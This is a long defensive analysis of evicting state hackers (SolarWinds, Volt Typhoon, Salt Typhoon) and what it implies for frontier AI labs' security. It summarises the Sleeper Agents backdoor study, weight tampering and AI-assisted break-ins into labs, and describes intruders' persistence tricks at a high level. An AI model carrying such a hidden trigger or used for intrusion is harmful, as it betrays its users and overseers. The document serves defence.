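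### Three to five days offline

CISA told agencies to expect to disconnect from the internet for three to five days. In slightly condensed form, this is what they do in that time:

1. Cut the network off from the internet.
2. Reset the Windows master key twice, so that forged logins stop working.
3. While the resets spread, delete the malware found during preparation.
4. Compare the firmware on network devices with the maker's hashes, reload it where possible, and restart the devices.
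5. Cancel any second-factor login device that nobody can account for.
6. Erase and rebuild the machines that the intruder altered.
7. Set up separate administrator accounts, and dedicated computers for using them.
8. Replace all the other secrets, including every user's password and the keys that network devices share.
9. Separate the cloud accounts from the office network, secure the cloud administrators' accounts, and then end every open session.
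10. Restart every server and workstation, and check that each task is complete on each machine.

The order of the steps depends largely on how stolen credentials work. If staff chose new passwords before the rebuild, a backdoor could record them. If the team ended the open cloud sessions before it secured the administrators' accounts, an intruder with one of those accounts could log in again. Disconnecting the network also limits the harm from a backdoor the team missed, which may still copy the new master key but can't send it anywhere until the network is back online.

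Some of the steps are compromises. CISA said that the agency might not need to rebuild a machine if the intruder read data on it but there is no sign that they altered the machine. A careful intruder leaves few signs, so an agency that follows this rule will sometimes fail to rebuild a machine that still gives the intruder access.

As an exception to the disconnection, CISA let an agency take only the compromised machines and accounts offline if it could authoritatively identify all of them. But CISA noted that an intruder with stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user, and few organisations could be sure they had found every compromised machine and account.

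Going offline would be especially hard for a frontier lab because it sells access to its models over the internet. Anthropic showed that a shutdown is possible when it switched off its two strongest models for everyone in June 2026, but an eviction would interrupt much more, including the staff's access to code and any training run on rented computers. A lab could keep its public service running only if that service shared no accounts or trusted connections with the rest of the company.

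CISA left the decision to reconnect to senior leaders, based on their confidence in the work. Agencies then had a further 60 days to bring all administrator accounts under tighter control. The deadline for the eviction was 16 July 2021, or 90 days after discovery for agencies that found further hacking later. The July deadline came seven months after CISA began responding to the SolarWinds campaign, so the process was slow even under government orders.

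### The danger of acting too early

Suppose an intruder has five footholds and the team has an 80 percent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the team has only a 33 percent chance of finding all five (0.8⁵). At 95 percent per foothold, that rises to 77 percent. This is one reason to replace every password, including those that seem safe, because a general reset can remove a foothold that nobody has found.

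After a partial eviction, the intruder can also compare the backdoors that were removed with those that still work, infer how the team found them, and avoid the same mistake in future. The Barracuda hackers rewrote their malware within days of the first clean-up, and the BRICKSTORM hackers responded to one investigation by installing a copy that would stay silent for months. In both cases the hackers knew they had been discovered, so the defenders had lost the advantage of surprise.

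But waiting gives the intruder more time to steal. CISA told Volt Typhoon's victims to disconnect and reset their credentials immediately. This differs from the patient approach of 2021, probably because the agencies already knew how the group operates. Volt Typhoon habitually copies the file that contains everyone's scrambled passwords, so a victim can assume that all of them are stolen without spending weeks mapping the intrusion. CISA also allowed victims that need to avoid alerting the hackers, for intelligence purposes for example, to quietly reduce what the affected accounts can do.

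Whether a lab should cut off an intruder immediately or investigate first depends on what the intruder is doing. If the intruder is copying model weights out of the network, the lab should cut the connection at once, even though this will alert the intruder, because it can't recall a stolen copy. If the lab has found a dormant backdoor on a laptop without direct access to the weights, spending a couple of weeks looking for other backdoors is probably worth the risk, especially if it can restrict the laptop's permissions while it looks.

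### CISA's planning tool

CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) introduced a free tool for planning evictions. It has a database of countermeasures and a web application that assembles them into a plan. Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, said that organisations had struggled for years to choose the right steps and sequence them correctly.

Users first select what the hackers did from ATT&CK, a standard public catalogue of hacking techniques. If they select the theft of stored passwords, for example, the tool adds the countermeasures that apply to it. The database has more than 100 countermeasures, and CISA says a user can produce a tailored plan within minutes. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide* describes ready-made templates for particular groups, including Volt Typhoon. Users can also paste in a written report, and the tool will pick out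 the catalogue number of any technique the report lists.

If the investigators missed a technique the intruders used, the tool will leave countermeasures against it out of the plan, unless they are among the few it adds to every custom plan. CISA doesn't guarantee that the database is accurate or complete, and warns that using it could cause systems to fail. A good AI model could improve the plan by reading the investigators' raw notes, recognising techniques that nobody has numbered, and fitting the steps to the network. That would save some expert time, though writing the plan is probably not what makes evictions slow.

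### Volt Typhoon's five years

The February 2024 advisory reported that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American networks for at least five years. The US agencies that issued it believe the group is preparing to disrupt power, water and other services during a crisis, so the group has good reason to wait.

The group stays in mainly by using valid credentials, which it keeps up to date. Over four years at one victim, it probably copied the password file from three of the machines that run the Windows login system. At another, it copied the file twice in nine months. A company that changed everyone's password once a year without knowing about the intruder would have locked the group out only if the group had no other way back to those machines. The group did very little else once it had the passwords, and in some cases it may have avoided using them outside working hours.

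The best-documented victim is a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which supplies electricity and water but generates no power. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* dates the break-in to February 2023. The utility hadn't discovered it when the FBI phoned on a Friday in November. According to the American Public Power Association, Nick Lawler of the utility thought the call was a scam, partly because the caller wanted him to click a link sent to his personal email. Lawler took down the agent's name and called the local FBI office himself.

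Federal officials then asked to keep watching the hackers to learn more about their methods, which left the network exposed for about another month. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* puts the group's access at more than 300 days. At most 290 days passed between the start of February and the FBI's call, so the figure presumably includes some of that extra month.

The month of watching may have helped other victims more than it helped Littleton. The hackers were looking for the utility's operating procedures and grid layout, and the delay gave them more time to look. Afterwards, the utility rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help and separated the important parts from one another. Before that, anyone with an administrator's credentials could reach everything. CISA later tested the new network by trying to break in. A year after the discovery, Lawler knew of no harm from the intrusion.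 That is encouraging, but this group often does nothing for long periods, so a quiet year is weaker evidence than usual.

### The relay network and its replacement

Volt Typhoon hides its location by connecting through other people's equipment. For some years it used hacked routers in homes and small offices, so a login to an American utility might seem to come from an American house. US authorities disrupted this relay network, known as the KV botnet, around the end of 2023.

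The disruption took away a route the hackers used, but it didn't evict them from any utility. A stolen password works just as well through a different router. *Silent Train* (2026), published in October by Black Lotus Labs, the security research team of the American telecoms company Lumen, describes a replacement system that the group was already using regularly in November 2023, shortly before the first takedown. The group used it more after the authorities disrupted the old system again.

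The new system is a supply of hacked devices that the group links into temporary chains. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) explains that the hackers use each chain once, against one target, then discard it and build another if they want to return. They often stay only hours or minutes and erase their traces before they leave. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) that the hackers could build a new chain in under two minutes and that their sessions lasted about four hours on average. He said the system was hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down".

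Some Chinese groups don't have to build their own relays. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs' *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) describes a supplier that provides them as a shared service. Blocking the addresses an intruder used last time is worth doing, but it will therefore rarely keep a state out for long.

### Still inside, or back again

When a group reappears in a network after an eviction, either its old access survived because the defenders missed a backdoor or a compromised password, or the eviction worked and the group broke in again.

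A lead in AI models helps more against a fresh break-in than against an intruder who returns with a saved password. Black Lotus Labs' investigation helped uncover at least four zero-days that Volt Typhoon had used, and probably a fifth, in software that companies use to manage their networks and computers. If a defender's model had found those flaws first, the group would have needed another way in. But fixing them would not have stopped the group from using a password it had saved from an earlier visit.

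Volt Typhoon seems to do both. Horka told Zetter that the hackers were also collecting credentials for long-term access. They can therefore keep a foothold in a network even when they are not active in it. A team that searched between two four-hour visits might find no malware or suspicious connections even though the hackers still had a working password. The "five years" in CISA's advisory may well include long stretches like this, since the advisory describes the group returning to the same organisations over several years to check and improve its access.

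Investigators can sometimes tell from how a new visit began whether the hackers kept a foothold or broke in again. A login with an old password points to a surviving foothold, while the use of a newly discovered flaw suggests a new break-in. CISA told agencies to watch for failed logins after they replaced the credentials of their network devices. Many failures will come from a forgotten program that still has the old password, but one might come from an intruder trying it. If the hackers have deleted the logs, the victim may never know which happened, and should both repeat the eviction and fix the flaw.

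### Starting again on new machines

Littleton's solution, a clean rebuild, avoids having to find every foothold. The organisation sets up a new network with a new login system, moves across what it needs, and shuts the old one down. A rebuild can also make stolen knowledge of the network out of date. Dragos, the company whose sensors the utility was installing at the time, reports that changes to the network's design removed the hackers' advantages. A lab would need to run the firmware checks described earlier on the new machines, and the new network's security would otherwise depend on what the lab moved across from the old one.

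A lab that moves to a new network would certainly bring its code. An intruder who could edit that code may have added a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, or a line that fetches a program from outside. The lab can reduce the danger by moving only the source code and rebuilding every program with fresh tools. If SolarWinds had copied its build server to a new network, it would have copied the intruder's malware too. A model can read every change made since the suspected break-in, which few human teams would have time to do, but it might miss a subtle one.

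Data is less dangerous than programs because it does nothing until a program opens it. The risk is that a file exploits a flaw in the program that reads it. Saved settings deserve more suspicion than documents because they control how a machine behaves. The Barracuda hackers put a backdoor where customers would reinstall it by restoring their own backups. Rewriting settings from scratch is tedious, but AI models are good at it.

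A file of model weights is mostly numbers, but some formats can also contain code that runs when someone loads the file. The lab can convert the weights on an isolated machine to a format that holds only numbers. An intruder might also have changed the numbers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. They found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly reported a state doing this to a lab's model.

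If the lab recorded a hash of the weights offline when training finished, it can check whether anyone has altered them since. The hash won't reveal tampering during training, so if the intruder was present then, the lab could either train the model again, at enormous cost, or accept some doubt about whether it is sound. Either option is a problem for a lab that wants its best model to review the code and supervise the rebuild. The lab could have an older model, or another company's, review the same code and then compare the results.

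Staff accounts may be the easiest way for an intruder to follow the lab onto its new network. Each employee has to prove who they are before getting an account there. If the lab emails an invitation to the employee's old address, the intruder can accept it first. Handing out new login devices in person avoids this. When someone phones to say they have lost their device, the lab should do what Lawler did and call back on a number it already trusts. These steps don't remove a spy who is an employee, because that person will also receive a new device.

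A lab cannot rebuild its suppliers' systems. Volt Typhoon has targeted companies that manage other organisations' computers, presumably because those companies can access their customers' networks. A lab that moves to new machines and then gives the same contractor the same permissions may let an intruder back in on the first day.

A full rebuild is therefore much more practical for a small utility than for a company with tens of thousands of servers. A lab could begin with a small clean area that holds the weights and the login system, and treat the rest of its network as hostile. Any intruder still in the old part would be contained rather than evicted, but the lab could protect what matters most without first replacing everything.

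### What AI can speed up

A model can shorten the work that consists of reading, writing and checking. It does much less for the parts that consist of waiting.

| Part of the eviction | What takes the time | How much a model helps |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the intrusion | Tracing which credentials opened which systems | A lot |
| Preparing replacements | Rewriting settings and testing that programs still run | A lot |
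| The days offline | Waiting for changes to spread, restarting machines, finding laptops | A little |
| Replacing equipment | Ordering, delivery and installation | Hardly at all |
| Watching for a return | Waiting for the intruder to do something | It can watch more closely, but not sooner |

These are judgements based on what models do well elsewhere, not measurements. Even so, they are another reason to think early access may also help against intruders already inside. If mapping and preparation take a week instead of two months, the intruder has less time to steal, and the defenders are less likely to alert the intruder. Most of this work doesn't seem to need a model that nobody else has.

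AI can also make the new network harder to break into by helping to prove that its software is safe. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries a program on some inputs, a proof establishes that the code has a certain property on every input the proof covers. A separate program can check each step of the proof. Such proofs take a lot of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. A model good at both code and mathematics could probably do much of this work.

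Proofs like these would be useful when files move from the old network to the new one. If a lab could prove that the program that opens the files never makes a memory error, a common flaw that attackers exploit, it could move old data with much less worry. But each proof covers only what it states, so a proof for inputs up to a certain size doesn't cover larger ones. A program proven memory-safe will still accept a stolen password, and a tampered compiler can turn proven source code into an unsafe program. The proofs also don't remove an intruder from the old network.

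A model can estimate the losses from going offline and plan the order of the shutdown, but the lab's leaders still have to decide to stop work. They have to weigh the certain loss of several days against an intruder who may not be there. They will be tempted to settle for a quick clean-up, especially if competitors are still training.

Defenders also have to decide when the network is clean. Suppose an intruder kept one password through the eviction and returns at random times, averaging two visits every nine months, the rate at which one Volt Typhoon victim had its password file stolen. There is about a 64 percent chance that the intruder won't appear during 60 days of watching. Over a full year, that chance falls to about 7 percent. A real intruder might come back sooner to see what still worked, or might stay away after noticing the eviction. A better model would be more likely to recognise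 a visit, but the lab would still have to wait for one.

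## Salt Typhoon: an eviction that took years

In 2024, America's largest telephone companies learned that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon were inside their networks. The utility in Littleton had removed its intruders by building a new network, but the telephone companies could not do that, and it is still unclear whether the hackers have gone. Salt Typhoon's hackers are spies, whereas US officials think Volt Typhoon is preparing for sabotage.

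### What the hackers took

The campaign had been running for years when it became public. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory backed by agencies from 13 countries, traces the hackers' operations to at least 2021. It links them to three Chinese companies that work for China's military and intelligence services. The agencies did not adopt the name Salt Typhoon because the activity they describe only partly overlaps with what the security industry tracks under that name, so some of it may be the work of other groups.

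Phone company records show who contacted whom, so a spy can learn a lot from them without listening to calls. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* reports that the hackers took these records in bulk, mostly about people in the Washington area. In a limited number of cases, they also went after text messages and listened to calls. Their reported targets included Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris.

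The hackers also reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. Access to these systems could show China which of its spies the US was watching. An FBI official said they were "only one of several targets", according to CyberScoop's *U.S. government says Salt Typhoon is still in telecom networks*. Early press reports had treated the wiretap systems as the main target.

IEEE ComSoc's *WSJ* (2024) relays a New York Times report that Microsoft's security researchers noticed unusual activity in 2024, and that the carriers might otherwise still not have known about the intrusion. A present-day AI model might well have noticed sooner if the carriers had kept good logs for it to read. The warning signs investigators later published include unexpected accounts and gaps in a router's records.

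The US government began investigating in the spring of 2024. In early December, Jeff Greene of CISA told reporters that it was "impossible for us to predict a time frame" for full eviction. He said the hackers had penetrated each victim to a different depth, so each needed its own plan. Officials also did not yet know the full scope of the campaign. That week the White House said the hackers had compromised at least eight American carriers, and the count later rose to nine.

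### Removed, contained or still there

Over the following months AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and other carriers said they had removed the hackers or "contained" the incident. The second claim is much weaker, because a carrier can contain intruders without evicting them. CyberScoop's 2025 investigation, *A house full of open windows*, reported that US officials still insisted the group was active in American networks. Experts told CyberScoop that the carriers' statements were full of legal language and described only one moment.

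Silas Cutler of the security company Censys complained that he had too few specific traces of Salt Typhoon to search for it reliably. With so few traces, it is hard to confirm either a carrier's claim that the hackers are gone or a sceptic's claim that they are still there.

In the August 2025 advisory, which drew on investigations up to July, the agencies still described how the hackers got in as a "critical information gap" and urged companies to keep hunting for them. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Salt Typhoon had got into the email of staff on several committees of the House of Representatives. Reuters could not verify the report (*China hacked email systems of US congressional committee staffers, FT reports*, 2026), and China's embassy rejected it. If the report is right, the group was still getting into important American systems, but this does not show whether it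 was still in the carriers' networks.

In February, Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing" and estimated that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries (Johnson, 2026, *FBI*, CyberScoop). He was talking about Salt Typhoon and the rest of China's intelligence apparatus, and did not say that the hackers were still inside any particular American carrier. He also said that the companies that had worked with the government early had been the most successful at limiting the damage. Some carriers may therefore be free of the hackers while others are not.

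As of December 2026, several carriers say the hackers are out or contained, but officials have not publicly confirmed this for the whole industry, and the group is still operating. A better model could have searched the carriers' networks more thoroughly, but it could not have restored the records the hackers deleted, so some doubt about whether they are gone would probably remain.

### The equipment that Chinese carriers kept

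Three Chinese state-owned carriers also openly keep equipment in American data centres. Between 2019 and 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, denied or revoked licences for China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom on national security grounds. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (August 2026) found that these decisions limited what the companies could sell but did not make them remove their equipment or cut their connections.

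Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* reports that China Mobile's American subsidiary listed 39 network sites in 27 buildings. One witness called the subsidiary "basically a sales team", and its Hong Kong headquarters approved orders for data centre space and connections. China Telecom's subsidiary kept no independent records of its traffic, so its American staff couldn't tell whether the parent company had changed a route.

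The committee also looked for a link to Salt Typhoon. In routing data from four days in September 2024, China Mobile International's network appeared at least 192 times on routes to servers that CISA had tied to the hackers. The committee said this did not definitively link the company to the campaign, and it did not allege that the American subsidiary's employees knew about the campaign. The evidence is weak, because internet traffic normally crosses several companies' networks and a large Chinese carrier will be on many routes. The committee's broader worry, that Beijing could use the equipment to watch or divert traffic, doesn't depend on the routing data.

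The equipment at these sites, which the committee calls "footholds", is easier to find than a hidden backdoor, because the companies have contracts for the space and anyone with a subpoena can learn where it is. A stronger model would not help much with removing it, since the committee's complaint is that the FCC lacks the authority. The model might help detect misuse. The committee counted nearly 109,000 incidents in which Chinese or Hong Kong networks apparently claimed American internet addresses without permission, and acknowledged that some were probably mistakes. A model could pick out the ones that look deliberate.

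### The warning from 2022

In November 2026 EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, published a report on weaknesses in American phone networks, which it had obtained by suing CISA. CISA had commissioned the report and withheld it from the public since June 2022. The report warned of "major structural vulnerabilities", according to Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account. Much of the report is about SS7, an old system that phone networks worldwide use to coordinate calls and messages.

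Senator Ron Wyden has argued that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress could have set mandatory security standards in time to prevent the hacks. This is doubtful because two former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers did not get into the carriers through SS7, though one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance. The hackers had also been operating since at least 2021, so they may already have been inside some carriers by the time the report was finished. Wyden's argument is stronger if the standards would also have covered passwords and logs.

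CISA said it had not adopted the recommendations because the report made technical claims without the evidence needed to check them. Kevin Briggs, a former CISA official who helped commission the report, said his superiors were afraid of damaging the agency's relationship with the industry. A model could have tested some of the claims, but if Briggs is right, that would have made little difference, because CISA didn't want to publish criticism of the carriers.

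### Known flaws and stolen passwords

In 2025, Cisco Talos published its investigation of intrusions into Cisco equipment at several large American carriers. It concluded that the hackers had logged in to the Cisco devices with genuine credentials in all but one incident. In the remaining incident, they had probably used a 2018 flaw that Cisco had long since fixed. Talos could not always tell how the hackers had first obtained the credentials. The hackers had kept access to one network for more than three years.

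The joint advisory puts more weight on software flaws. The agencies reported that the hackers were having "considerable success" exploiting publicly known flaws, and listed examples from 2018 to 2024 in equipment made by Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Talos had found no evidence that the hackers used two of the Cisco flaws on that list. Most likely, the two investigations covered different victims, since Talos wrote about American carriers and the agencies wrote about several industries around the world. Neither investigation found the hackers using a zero-day.

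This weakens the case that a model lead would have protected the carriers. A model searching for unknown flaws would have found different ones from those the hackers are known to have used. It could have helped more by listing every router, checking which ones lacked patches that had been available for years, and preparing the updates. But if investigators don't know how the hackers got into some of the networks, they can't rule out a zero-day there.

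Once inside, the hackers collected more credentials. They copied routers' settings files, which often contain passwords, some of them scrambled so weakly that anyone could recover the originals. They also recorded traffic between the routers and the central servers that check staff logins. Then they changed the settings to keep their access. The main changes that Talos and the agencies describe were these:

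| Change to a router or switch | What the hackers gained |
|---|---|
| Adding their own addresses to the list of permitted ones | Their connections passed the device's filter |
| Opening an extra remote-login service, or adding their own key to an existing one | A way in that didn't depend on an employee's password |
| Adding a login server that they controlled | The device could ask the hackers' own server whether to let them in |
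| Changing the address from which a device makes connections | Other devices mistook them for a permitted machine |
| Creating tunnels between devices | Their traffic blended in with the network's own |

The hackers' changes to a router's settings can outlast a patch because an update normally keeps those settings so that the network continues to work. The changes also look like an administrator's work, and the hackers routinely cleared the logs that might have shown otherwise. One of their programs, JumbledPath, tried to erase records on the machines it passed through. Sometimes the hackers used one carrier's equipment only to reach another's, so a carrier could be part of the campaign without being its target.

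A strong model would probably have helped the carriers most by reviewing router settings. A large carrier has thousands of routers, and a model could read all their settings and flag any router that trusts an unfamiliar login server. Talos recommends storing approved settings centrally and never relying on a router's own copy. But if an intruder has been present for three years, someone may have saved the intruder's changes as part of the approved version. A simple comparison would then find no difference, while a model that analyzed what each line does might still flag one that had no good purpose. This is an inference, and a public model might do the job just as well.

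### Why the carriers could not clean up quickly

The age of the equipment was one obstacle. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, said in Axios' *The long, complex road to securing U.S. telcos* that many of the systems, including landlines, were nearly 50 years old. They were not designed to protect the kind of information they now carry. Newer devices were a problem too. Salt Typhoon had reportedly targeted four kinds of device, and Censys found more than 200,000 of them exposed to the internet, most in the US. Some were not vulnerable, and some did not belong to carriers, but the number had fallen by only a quarter in the six months after October 2024.

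Mergers made it harder to know what needed cleaning. Large carriers have bought many smaller ones, and each purchase brings in more machines, accounts and old mistakes. Steinhauer said that a buyer can miss a server when it lists its new equipment. In its December 2024 guidance, CISA told carriers to keep an inventory of their devices, log activity and change default passwords, which suggests that some were not already doing so.

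The mergers also complicated the systems that control who can log in to what. Laura Galante, who led the US government's centre for cyber threat intelligence until January 2025, told CyberScoop that the carriers' ability to manage this access would help determine whether Chinese spies remained. If a carrier has several login systems that accept one another's logins, cancelling a stolen password in one may leave the thief with access through another.

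Phone companies also had to keep their service running. CISA had expected agencies evicting the SolarWinds hackers to go offline for three to five days, but a national phone company can't cut off emergency calls for that long. It has to clean one part of the network while other parts, which may still contain the hackers, stay connected. Replacing all the equipment is no easier. Marc Rogers, a veteran telecoms security expert, told Defense One that large programmes to replace telecoms equipment were like "bulldozing an entire city and building a new one". He was talking about foreign-made equipment, but compromised equipment is about as hard to replace.

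A model could have made the inventory and the mapping of logins much faster, and it could have helped with flaws that nobody had the staff to fix. CyberScoop describes *Ransacked*, a University of Florida project that found more than 100 flaws in seven programs used to run the core of 4G and 5G networks. Ordinary testing tools worked poorly on phone protocols, so the researchers built their own. Nathaniel Bennett, a student and the lead author, spent months contacting the programs' maintainers. Some never replied, and many of those who did lacked the people or the expertise to make repairs, so he ended up writing most of the patches.

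Today's models could do much of Bennett's work, probably much faster. But there is no sign that Salt Typhoon used any of these flaws, and the carriers would still have had to install the patches without interrupting calls.

### T-Mobile's severed cable

T-Mobile was an unlikely success, having acknowledged eight data breaches between 2018 and early 2023, one of which exposed the data of more than 76 million people. Jeff Simon, then its chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company started hunting for Salt Typhoon in the summer of 2024 and found nothing. That autumn, its engineers noticed someone running commands on its routers, apparently to learn the network's layout. Simon said the behaviour wasn't "inherently malicious" but was unusual enough to catch their attention, according to Claims Journal's *T-Mobile Engineers Spotted Hackers Running Commands on Routers* (2024).

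PhoneArena retells a fuller account that T-Mobile gave Bloomberg in August 2026. A router in a California data centre seemed to be communicating with another T-Mobile device near the company's headquarters in Bellevue, Washington. Staff checked the California router and found it switched off. They traced the traffic to another company's router in Chicago, which the hackers had disguised as the one in California. Simon and three colleagues then went to the data centre near Bellevue and cut the device's cable with scissors. They could have disconnected it remotely, but Simon thought the low-tech solution was better.

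The hackers had been active for fewer than ten days and had tried to reach less than 1 percent of T-Mobile's routers. Simon said they had taken advantage of the way phone networks normally communicate with each other, rather than exploiting a software flaw. In *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (2024), he said that they had not reached customers' calls, voicemails or texts, and that T-Mobile could not be certain they were Salt Typhoon. T-Mobile's November 2026 security report does name the group. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) points out that the report has too little technical detail for outsiders to verify how far the hackers got.

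Some of T-Mobile's success came from what it had done since its earlier breaches. Wherever the technology allows, employees log in using FIDO2, which doesn't rely on a password a thief could reuse. Most of them don't know their own passwords, which are 128 random characters long and change every week. The company had also divided its network into layers and kept detailed logs. The rest came from having a network that was easier to defend, with newer 5G equipment, few landlines and almost no operations abroad.

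However, T-Mobile's intruders had only just arrived, so its logs covered the whole intrusion. Simon himself said that when hackers have been in a network for years, it is very hard to find out how they first got in, and therefore hard to be confident that they are gone. Cutting one cable would have done little for a carrier with altered settings on hundreds of routers.

The published accounts credit T-Mobile's engineers, logs and network design, and do not mention an AI model. A model might have spotted the strange commands a few days earlier. It could have made a bigger difference at the other carriers by giving every router the attention T-Mobile's engineers gave theirs. The case also shows that a search that finds no intruders can quickly go out of date, since these intruders appeared after months of hunting had found no one.

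### How a lab differs from a phone company

In some ways a frontier lab is more like T-Mobile than AT&T. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies without landlines or decades of mergers behind them, although Google DeepMind is part of a much larger and older company. A lab also has fewer places to search. It can pause training for a week, which is very expensive but doesn't cut off emergency calls as shutting down a phone network would. It would have more difficulty stopping the service its customers use.

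On the other hand, a lab's network changes much faster than a carrier's. A carrier's router may do the same job for years, so an unexplained change to its settings ought to stand out. At a lab, engineers and AI agents create machines, accounts and permissions every day, so a record of normal activity may be out of date within a week. A strong model could be more valuable at a lab than at a carrier, because it could check the reason for each change as it happened.

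A lab also depends heavily on other companies. T-Mobile's intruders came through a connected carrier, and a lab has similar connections to the cloud companies whose computers it rents. T-Mobile's staff could go to the data centre and cut the cable themselves, but a lab that rents its machines might have to ask the cloud company to do it. The lab also can't use its own model to search the cloud company's internal logs without permission, and it can't easily inspect the factories that make its chips and servers.

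The House committee said that China Mobile's American sites connected the company to private networks used by major US technology companies. Defense One's account does not name those companies or mention any AI lab, so this is not evidence that China has access to one. But a lab could have a supplier with such a connection and not know about it.

The biggest difference between a phone carrier and a lab is what the hackers want. Hackers who spy on phone calls have to stay in the network, because there are new calls every day, so a carrier that removes them after two years still protects all later calls. A hacker who copies a lab's model weights needs to succeed only once, and removing the hacker afterwards would protect the next model but not the stolen one. A lab therefore needs to find intruders about as quickly as T-Mobile did, and even a few days could be too long if hackers can copy the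 weights out in hours.

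## What is known about state access to frontier labs

No public evidence shows that a state attacker has a foothold in a frontier lab today. There is good evidence that people have stolen secrets from the labs and broken into their systems, and outside reviewers think a capable state could get in too. Some analysts infer that Chinese intelligence is probably inside already.

### Stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, found no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No case seems to have become public since. Anthropic disclosed two break-ins in 2026 and said neither reached its weights.

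In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. The public learned of the leak because anyone could download the files. A state that stole a model would keep it to itself, so the theft would probably not appear in the public record for some time.

### Espionage and break-ins

The best-established case of espionage involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of ordinary trade secret theft. The US Justice Department said he copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together. He did this in 2022 and 2023, while setting up an AI company in China. The charges did not concern model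 weights.

Ding's job gave him access, so he did not need to exploit a software flaw. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google searched his older network records only after it learned, at the end of 2023, that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. The records still existed, so Google could see what he had taken. A lab that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had much less evidence.

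The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may be right, but OpenAI has not published its reasons for this belief, and attribution is difficult even for agencies that do it full time.

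Security startups have got into both leading labs in 2026. Researchers at one startup, Hacktron, said they used Anthropic's Claude to get into ChatGPT in "less than 72 hours" (CBS News, *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, 2026). They were looking for flaws to report as part of a bug-hunting program, not carrying out an attack (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026).

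Another startup, Cathedral, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in October that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-hunting program. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

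Neither startup got near the weights, as far as anyone has said. But if a small company can get into a lab's systems in a few days, a state group with a larger staff and several years to try has probably had opportunities too. Internal messages would be a good place for such a group to start, since engineers often paste access keys into them. The flaws the startups used have presumably been fixed, but that would not remove anyone who had already used them to get in.

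Unauthorised people have also used a model that Anthropic was withholding. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an access key. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of Anthropic's risk report, reports that the key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. By then the wider access path had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, though nobody took weights or breached the core networks.

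There is no sign that these contractors worked for a state. The case matters to the argument about early access because outsiders could use a model for two weeks that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. An intruder with a foothold and an employee's credentials might be able to do the same for much longer. The lab's model lead would then be smaller than the lab thought, even if the intruder never stole the weights.

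The labs also have to worry about the people they hire. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. The filing doesn't show that any of these applicants got a job. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing and also mentions a recording device hidden in an OpenAI meeting room. An OpenAI engineer accused of hiding the device has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The accusation against the engineer doesn't show who wanted the recordings.

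### How well the labs could resist a state

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 on the RAND scale. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. The difference hardly matters here, because even a lab that fully met SL3 would be ready only for criminals and disloyal employees.

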